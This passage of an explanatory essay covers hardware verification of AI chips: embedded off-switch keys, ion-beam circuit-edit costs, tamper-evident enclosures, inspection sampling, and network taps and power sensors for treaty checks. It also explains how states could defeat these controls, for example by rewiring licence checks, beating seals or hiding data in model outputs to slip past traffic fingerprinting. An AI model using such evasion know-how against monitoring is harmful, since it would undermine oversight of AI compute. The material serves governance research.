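Using different keys for each batch conflicts with hardwiring them. The factory prints a hardwired key through its masks, so a new key requires at least one new mask, and nobody can change the key on chips already in use. Antifuses would make it cheap to vary the keys, but Petrie avoids them because someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. A designer could instead hardwire several public keys and require a signature for each.

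The authoriser also has to avoid losing the keys, because without them no chip could renew its licence. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each backup gives a thief another target, so the keys would need to be protected as strongly as a state's most sensitive codes.

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through supply-chain tampering than through attacks on finished chips. For instance, an agent inside a design company or factory could make every block accept a second public key.

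### The price of one edit and of millions

People who disagree about the cost of editing chips are often estimating the cost of different jobs. Jonathan Happel, who sells tamper protection, estimated that changing a chip's logic probably costs less than $1,000. He based this on university rental prices of $100 to $350 an hour for a FIB, and assumed that one modification takes less than an hour on the machine plus about a day of preparation. Ansari, by contrast, holds that attacks on individual chips do not scale, even for states.

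Happel has a commercial interest in making bare chips look easy to alter, but the rental prices are public and the estimate fits the range that EAG Laboratories quotes. The day of preparation is less well supported, because it comes from IOActive's work on the RP2350, where the chip did not have to survive.

The table compares one edit with the first fleet-cost example and with the 1,000-edit version above.

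| Job | Edits made | Total cost | Per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit on one chip | 1 | Under $1,000 | Not applicable |
| One edit on each of 10,000 chips | About 11,100 | $94 million | $9,400 |
| 1,000 edits on each of 10,000 chips | About 17 million | $2.3 billion | $229,000 |

Happel could be right about the first row, but that would be little evidence about the third. Ansari's claim is wrong for the second row but much more plausible for the third. A regulator who hears that physical attacks "don't scale" should ask how many separate places an attacker would have to edit.

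Automation could lower the cost in the third row. EAG Laboratories wrote in 2020 that FIB tools were not fully automated and that success depended heavily on the operator. But a thousand nearly identical edits at known positions would be easier to automate than the one-off repairs such laboratories usually do. If each edit took six minutes, the total would fall to about $740 million, or $74,000 per chip, mostly for ruined chips. A state would then gain more by raising its success rate than by buying more machines.

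### Beams that are wider than the wires

The success rate depends partly on the beam's size relative to the wires it has to cut. Petrie doubts that common FIBs can edit AI accelerators, based on *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016), which examined the limits of these machines at the 14-nanometre generation.

Nvidia gives the H100's process as TSMC 4N, which WikiChip lists in the 5-nanometre class. Process names are brands, not measurements. In the basic version of the 5-nanometre class, neighbouring transistor gates are 51 nanometres apart and the finest wires 28 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. Online discussions of these attacks have wrongly placed the H100 on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* gives 48 and 23 nanometres for the main version of that process, so the mistake makes the H100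 look slightly harder to edit than it is. The more recent Blackwell B200 uses a related process called 4NP, according to TechInsights' *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025).

In 2020, EAG Laboratories said the smallest hole its equipment could make was 100 nanometres wide. On a 5-nanometre-class chip, such a hole would span three or four of the finest wires. An edit can still work if the operator finds a place where the target wire has enough space around it or runs through a coarser layer.

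Ion beams have improved more slowly than chips. Livengood and Tan (2014), in *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam*, calculated that chip features had shrunk 36-fold in just over 20 years, while the standard gallium beam had improved about sixfold. Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016), in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, explained why the work gets much harder with each chip generation. The operator follows the cut in an image formed by electrons that the beam knocks loose. A clear image takes a certain number of ions per pixel, and every ion also removes material. When features shrink to 70 percent of their former width, a pixel has half the area, so the same number of ions digs twice as deep. Because the wires are also thinner, the difficulty grows by a factor of 1/0.7³, or about three, per generation.

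All of these researchers worked at Intel, which needed the edits to succeed. In 2016, Greenzweig and colleagues judged the problem to be "at the feasibility limit", but the 7-nanometre edits that EAG Laboratories reported came just four years later. The practice has also reached companies that design AI chips. Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents work on advanced chips at Amazon's Annapurna Labs, using a low-energy beam from the back of the chip.

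Finer beams are in development or already in use. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that circuit editors moved from gallium to neon for some work, and that helium and neon are potentially more precise than gallium. Livengood and Tan noted that helium beams had already cut structures smaller than 10 nanometres in gold and other thin films. Cutting a test film is much easier than rewiring a processor without breaking it, but there is no reason to treat 28-nanometre spacing as a permanent barrier.

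The spacing still helps a designer who plans for it. In a chip with a single halting mechanism, the attacker can search along the whole "run" or "stop" wire for the easiest place to cut. In an embedded off-switch, that wire can be very short, lie in the lowest layer and be surrounded by essential circuits. However, if all the blocks have the same layout, a good place to cut in one is a good place to cut in all of them. Petrie suggests drawing several layouts of the same design. The attacker must then study each layout, but only once, however many blocks use it.

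### Access from the back and memory on top

A laboratory would probably edit an accelerator like the H100 from the back, which is also the surface through which the chip sheds its heat. A thousand edits could leave a thousand holes in that surface. No published test shows how long an accelerator would last in that condition. If many failed after a month at full power, the laboratory's success rate would overstate the share of chips that remained usable.

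Petrie also proposes hiding some blocks in the logic layer of the stacked memory. That layer sits beneath the memory dies, so an attacker would have to get through or around them without breaking them. But an accelerator has only a few stacks (six in the full H100 design), and a state with its own memory industry might try to replace those stacks with ones that contain no blocks. This would avoid circuit editing, although swapping stacks inside a finished package is also delicate work.

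### Moving the power wiring to the back

In most chips, power and signals share the wiring layers on the front. Chipmakers are now moving the power wiring to the back, which the research centre imec says reduces congestion and delivers power more efficiently. Although security isn't the reason for the change, it makes the transistors harder to reach from the back because they now sit between two sets of wiring.

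Intel already uses this arrangement in its 18A process, which is in production, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. Samsung plans to use it in its 2-nanometre generation, and TSMC in its A16 process. By mid-2026, an improved version of 18A had entered risk production, the stage before full-scale manufacturing, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026).

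The metal hinders optical attacks most. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) predicts that laser probing and detecting the transistors' glow will stop working on these chips, because light can no longer reach the transistors. Laser glitching from the back should also become harder. Engineers are turning to electron beams instead, but these need a clear line of sight, so engineers have to cut access holes with a FIB. The front is a poor alternative because most high-performance chips will have more than ten layers there, and most local connections run in the lowest one. The paper proposes finding the best places for holes using simulations and the chip's test data, which a hostile state would probably lack.

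Back-side power could be especially useful alongside thousands of security blocks. An edit from the back has to cut through wiring that powers the surrounding circuits. The chip may tolerate one hole in that wiring, but a thousand could leave some circuits short of power even if each edit succeeded. This is a guess based on the geometry, and nobody has published a test of it.

Chipmakers are already finding ways to reach buried circuits. I-Connect007's *With PowerVia, Intel Achieves a Chipmaking Breakthrough* describes a test chip for which Intel had to redevelop many of its debugging techniques. The designers planted errors in it without telling the people checking the chip, who found them. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), from TSMC and Thermo Fisher Scientific, describes electron-beam probing of an A16 device. Thermo Fisher Scientific also says laboratories can reach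 buried circuits by precisely removing layers from either side. These methods are for finding faults, which is easier than making a thousand edits and returning the chip to service.

None of this protects the accelerators already in data centres. Nobody can add security blocks to a finished H100 or B200, and both chips have their power wiring on the front. Embedded off-switches need new silicon, so they could arrive in the same generation of accelerators as back-side power.

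## Sealed enclosures and inspections

A finished accelerator can still go inside a sealed enclosure that detects attempts to open it. Banks have kept their most valuable cryptographic keys in similar enclosures for decades.

### The boxes that protect bank PINs

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer in a protective case that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check the PINs that customers type into cash machines. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, banks wanted separate hardware largely because they worried about their own staff. In early models, opening the case triggered lid switches that cut power to the memory holding the keys, which erased them.

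An attacker could avoid the lid switches by cutting through the case, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches. A maintenance engineer could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the cryptographic keys on the next. By about 2000, the better products kept batteries and other replaceable parts outside a core set in solid epoxy. But someone with a little unsupervised time could still scrape away the epoxy and probe the chips.

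IBM's 4758, the leading commercial HSM of the early 2000s, had a monitored mesh around its whole circuit board. The mesh was a plastic sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material so that an attacker cutting inwards would struggle even to find the conductors. Breaking a conductor erased the keys. The 4758 also had a battery, so its alarm worked while it was unplugged, unlike a smart card's shield.

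Erasure can fail if the memory is very cold. Below about −20 °C, some memory chips keep their contents for several seconds without power, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The better HSMs therefore have temperature alarms, and radiation alarms too.

Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, but Anderson and Mike Bond broke it through its software interface. A programmer with access to the host computer could send the module a series of permitted commands that made it leak PINs or keys, without damaging the mesh. Most of these flaws came from older devices that the 4758 had to stay compatible with. Visa also sometimes required new operations, which introduced new flaws in every bank's HSMs.

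### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the top level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A level 4 module needs a complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and detection must trigger the erasure of unencrypted keys. The module also has to stay secure when an attacker pushes the voltage or temperature outside the normal range.

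The step from level 3 to level 4 is large. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard kept the lowest three and made the sixth its level 4. Anderson writes that experts could often break level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better commercial products fell between the two levels.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but little information about their physical defences is public, so it is hard to judge how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

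Critics of FIPS 140 also complained that it ignored attacks through a module's commands, the kind that defeated the 4758. A level 4 certificate would therefore give a governance scheme good evidence about the security of the enclosure, but much less about the security of the software inside it.

### An enclosure for an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne propose a similar box for AI chips as part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In their design, a guarantee processor monitors what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from the owner.

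The guarantees are "flexible" because authorised parties can update the rules after the hardware has shipped. This creates the same problem the 4758 had, since the guarantee processor has to accept new instructions for years. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design for others to audit and could require several parties to approve each update. These precautions are sensible, but a flaw in the update software could still be a class break, which no mesh would prevent.

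The enclosure could be tamper-evident, tamper-responsive or based on a physical unclonable function (PUF).

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. This kind of enclosure probably needs no battery, and they expect it to be the quickest to build.

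In a PUF-based enclosure, the walls contain a conductive mesh, and the guarantee processor derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the processor can no longer derive the key or sign reports. The enclosure needs no battery, because the key does not exist while the power is off. However, deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a fast attack might succeed between two measurements. The key also has to be present in the processor's circuits during use, which is the weakness that let researchers read on-chip PUFs with a laser. The enclosure would have to prevent anyone from reaching those circuits with a needle or laser without first damaging the mesh.

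A tamper-responsive enclosure measures its mesh continuously and reacts to a breach. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot block it at a single point. A battery keeps the sensors and the response working when the owner disconnects the power.

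The right response to a breach depends on what the attacker wants. Erasing the keys is enough for a bank, because a thief wants the keys. A state that opens its own accelerator wants the computing power, and erasing the keys leaves the circuits that provide it intact. The state could then take the chip to a laboratory and edit the licence check, with no alarm left to stop it. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a breach to disable the accelerator permanently if the enclosure is meant to enforce limits on future use.

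A PUF could have a similar effect if its key encrypted something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. But a state would need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to get all its chips working again, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

### Chip, tray or rack

The enclosure could surround one chip, a server tray with several accelerators, or a whole rack. The table compares the two extremes, and a tray falls between them.

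| | One chip | A rack |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting it | Requires close integration with each chip design | Can follow standard rack dimensions, so it is faster to design |
| Getting in | Probably requires tools such as a focused ion beam (FIB) | Offers a larger surface with more room for flaws |
| After one breach | Exposes one accelerator | Exposes every accelerator in the rack |
| After one failure | Costs one accelerator | Leaves a broken accelerator among working ones |

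A chip-sized enclosure can be fitted early in the supply chain, and the owner could add a larger one around it. An attacker would then have to get the ion beam or needles past the outer layer before starting on the inner one.

#### Heat

A bank's hardware security module on a plug-in card uses a few tens of watts at most, so IBM could wrap it in plastic without overheating it. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure around the chip alone would have to fit between the silicon and its cooler, so it would need to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure can contain the cooler, but then air or liquid has to carry the heat out through the wall. A rack of 72 such chips at full power gives off at least 86 kilowatts.

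An air-cooled enclosure needs holes, and an attacker could insert tools through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. These are only design ideas, and according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections with the high-performance chips used to train AI.

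#### Repairs

Never reopening the enclosure would be best for security, but this is difficult with hardware that often fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have about 12 interruptions a year.

Most of these failures might need only a restart. If one in ten left an accelerator permanently broken, a sealed rack would lose about five of its 72 accelerators over four years. The owner could install spares from the start, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory, and accept a cost of around 7 percent. Using spares is harder in networks where each chip relays data for its neighbours, such as Google's, because one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

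#### False alarms

bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor’s Hardware Security*, about a secure handheld computer, warns against relying on active erasure to protect stored cryptocurrency. A false trigger could wipe out keys worth millions of dollars, so the article recommends such erasure for secrets that the owner can afford to lose. An accelerator that disables itself permanently is worse in this respect than a bank's HSM, since the bank can reload its keys from a backup.

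Temperature causes the most trouble, according to Anderson, whose group bought hardware security modules (HSMs) on eBay that did not work when they arrived. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may not survive ordinary shipping. The supplier could wait until after delivery to switch on an accelerator's alarm, but the owner could then tamper with the accelerator first, unless inspectors escorted the shipment.

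In a rack-sized enclosure, one false alarm could destroy 72 accelerators worth more than $2 million. A careful operator would want the alarm threshold set high, which also lets an attacker do more without triggering the alarm.

### Whether a state could get in

Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, judging by the public literature, but that states can probably defeat them. They find it hard to estimate how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each additional device. Anderson says the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack. Both views can be right, because a state may know of unpublished attacks.

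The value of an enclosure depends heavily on the attacker's cost per device. Suppose every accelerator has its own enclosure, each attempt to open one costs $20,000, and half the attempts trigger permanent disablement. With the other values from the first fleet-cost example, a state that wants 10,000 unlocked chips would ruin about 12,200 others and spend $870 million, or $87,000 per working chip. Without enclosures, the cost would be $9,400 per chip. But if the laboratory learned to open 95 percent of enclosures at $2,000 each, the cost with enclosures would fall to about $13,500 per chip, and they would add little protection. No published measurements show which case is more realistic.

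Tests on real accelerators would help, but progress has been slow. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) expected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Jonathan Happel's company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures meant to prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. In a recruitment post, Happel, writing as jonathan h, sought engineers to design and prototype the sensor layers and conductive traces, but the post included no test results.

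Commercial demand may speed this up, because AI companies also want to protect their models from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on the accelerators that hold a company's most sensitive models. Data must be unencrypted while a chip computes with it, so the standard does not consider it enough to protect only the part that stores the keys. It leaves the choice of mechanism to each operator. An owner who buys an enclosure to prevent theft would also want it to work, which may not be true of an owner who installs one to comply with a treaty.

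### When evidence is enough

The US Navy had a similar problem with the paper keys for its cipher machines. The Walkers, a family of spies, sold these keys to the Soviet Union for over 20 years. Couriers carried such keys in "tattle-tale containers", which showed whether anyone had opened them. A stolen key is much less useful to the thief if its owner knows about the theft and can stop using the key.

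Treaty inspections rely on the same idea. Against a covert adversary, the enclosure can be breakable as long as a breach leaves a trace. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a simple condition for deterrence:

D × C > G

D is the chance of detection, C is the penalty the state would face if caught, and G is what it expects to gain by cheating. With a 95 percent chance of detection, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain to deter cheating. With a 10 percent chance, it has to be more than ten times the gain.

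Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify a treaty. Ansari also thinks tamper evidence is the right standard and compares it to nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither argument applies to an overt adversary, which would open the enclosures and ignore the inspectors.

#### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a sample of the enclosures instead of all of them. As with sampling dies, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the share of chips altered and n is the number checked. Checking a seal destroys no chip, so a sample of 300 requires little more than the inspectors' time.

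The formula holds if inspectors recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only a share s of breaches, f becomes f × s. The table shows results from both versions for a fleet of 100,000 accelerators and a sample of 300.

| Altered chips | Chance of detection, perfect inspectors | Chance of detection, half of breaches recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Practically certain | Practically certain |
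| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.15% |

Sampling therefore works well against a state that wants thousands of unlocked accelerators, even if the seals are mediocre, but it is almost useless if the state needs to open only one chip, for instance to steal a key that gives access to a valuable model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about physical modifications in general. Repeated visits help with the cases in between. Four visits a year, each with a new random sample of 300, would raise the chance of catching at least one of 100 altered chips from 26 to 70 percent.

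#### Seals that people have broken

Seals have a poor record against determined attackers. Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. More elaborate protection can be defeated too. In the 1980s, IBM wound fine sensing wire around a device and set it in epoxy, but an attacker could slowly wear the epoxy away until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around them. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a working, battery-powered chip in a commercial security token that used similar protection.

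Petrie and Aarne still think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. That seems right, because the attacker would have to repeat the work on each seal under the cameras. Seals can also carry a pattern that is hard to copy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests setting some components in clear resin filled with reflective particles. Inspectors would record where the particles lie and later check that the pattern still matches.

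Cankaya would never rely on seals or PUFs alone. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper evidence against a highly capable state, and wants cameras, sensors or guards from several countries to watch the hardware continuously. *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, a forum comment, points out that guards also make the enclosure easier to design, since it can have a door for repairs and only has to slow an intruder down long enough for someone to notice.

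Accelerators can help by sending signed messages every few seconds. A laboratory might need ten hours to edit a chip, which would send no messages during that time. The state could hide the gap with a decoy that holds the chip's key, as in location checks.

#### Repairs as cover

A chip that stops responding may also be broken. If one in ten interruptions required a repair, then at the interruption rate in Meta's figures, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 1,700 repairs a year. A state could alter 1,000 chips in seven months and claim that each one was away for repair. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise repairs or check each chip when it came back.

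Accidents cause a similar problem. Suppose one seal in 1,000 breaks by accident each year. The fleet would then have 100 such seals after a year, and a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 26 percent of the time. A state caught with a broken seal could blame a careless technician. If the inspectors always accepted this excuse, the seals would deter nobody, and if they never did, the treaty would soon collapse over an accident. Cankaya recommends that both sides measure the normal rate of false alarms beforehand and agree on steps for investigating each one.

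Those steps can become more intrusive as suspicion grows. MIRI suggests that inspectors could start with a visual check, which could cover most of a data centre. They could then open servers to look for undeclared parts, X-ray components and compare them with a known good example, or take hardware away and dismantle it completely. In the last step, they would use the imaging methods that find altered circuits.

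### Moving the check outside the chip

An alternative is to stop relying on the accelerator's own circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six mostly independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. Only one depends on security features inside the chip. Two use separate devices, either network taps that copy the data passing between machines or sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work.

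Separate devices, such as a tap on the network cable, could be added to accelerators already in use. Rewiring an accelerator's licence check would not affect the tap, so the state would have to attack the tap instead. A tap can be much simpler than an accelerator and gives off far less heat, which makes it easier to inspect and enclose.

#### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues have worked out one such device in detail. It would sit on the cables between a data centre's AI cluster and the outside world, and a check would work as follows:

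1. The device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes through.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the same data.

The sampling formula applies here too. If the owner has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. These checks can be automated, so large samples are more practical than they are for seals.

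The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the owner can see everything the inspectors receive and can recompute the hashes. Hard drives to store a year's data from 100,000 GPUs would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, even with very wasteful formatting. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of a data centre of that size.

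The main weakness is that a state could hide the results of a secret computation inside an AI model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster could leak tens of megabits per second this way. At 10 megabits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 16 hours. Closing this gap requires repeating computations so exactly that any hidden message shows up as a difference, and researchers are still working on how to do that. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the device in software and call for a hardware demonstration.

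The device also has to be on the only path data can take out of the cluster. MIRI examined other possible paths, including radio, sound, power cables and cooling water, and proposed metal screens, jamming, filters and surprise inspections to limit leaks through them. It accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second, because the same 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years to get out at 5 kilobits per second. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the cost of the cluster. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the full system.

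#### Measuring the power

Power sensors could reveal a different kind of cheating, in which the owner secretly runs a training job on chips that are supposed to be answering customers' questions. Researchers have begun testing this on Nvidia's H200. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 genuine five-second power recordings and 680 in which the workload was designed to mislead, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used separate current sensors and hid episodes of training within declared work. Both studies used hardware from the company Amodo Design. A result from one GPU may not carry over to a cluster of thousands.

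The sensors can leak secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal confidential data even when the GPU's protections are on. Averaged readings are safer but give inspectors less information about what the chip was doing.

#### What separate hardware still needs

Separate devices don't remove the need for physical security. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems for their sensor-based approach, and they expect that states could get around both the on-chip and the separate devices until research makes substantial progress. They consider measures that rely on people the closest to ready, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

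A tap or sensor only monitors accelerators, so a state that decides to break a treaty openly can unplug it and keep the accelerators running. Petrie and Aarne would prevent this by routing all of an accelerator's data through the guarantee processor, which could cut off the data, but the enclosure would have to stop the owner from bypassing the processor with another cable. No device at a declared data centre can detect accelerators that the state keeps somewhere else.
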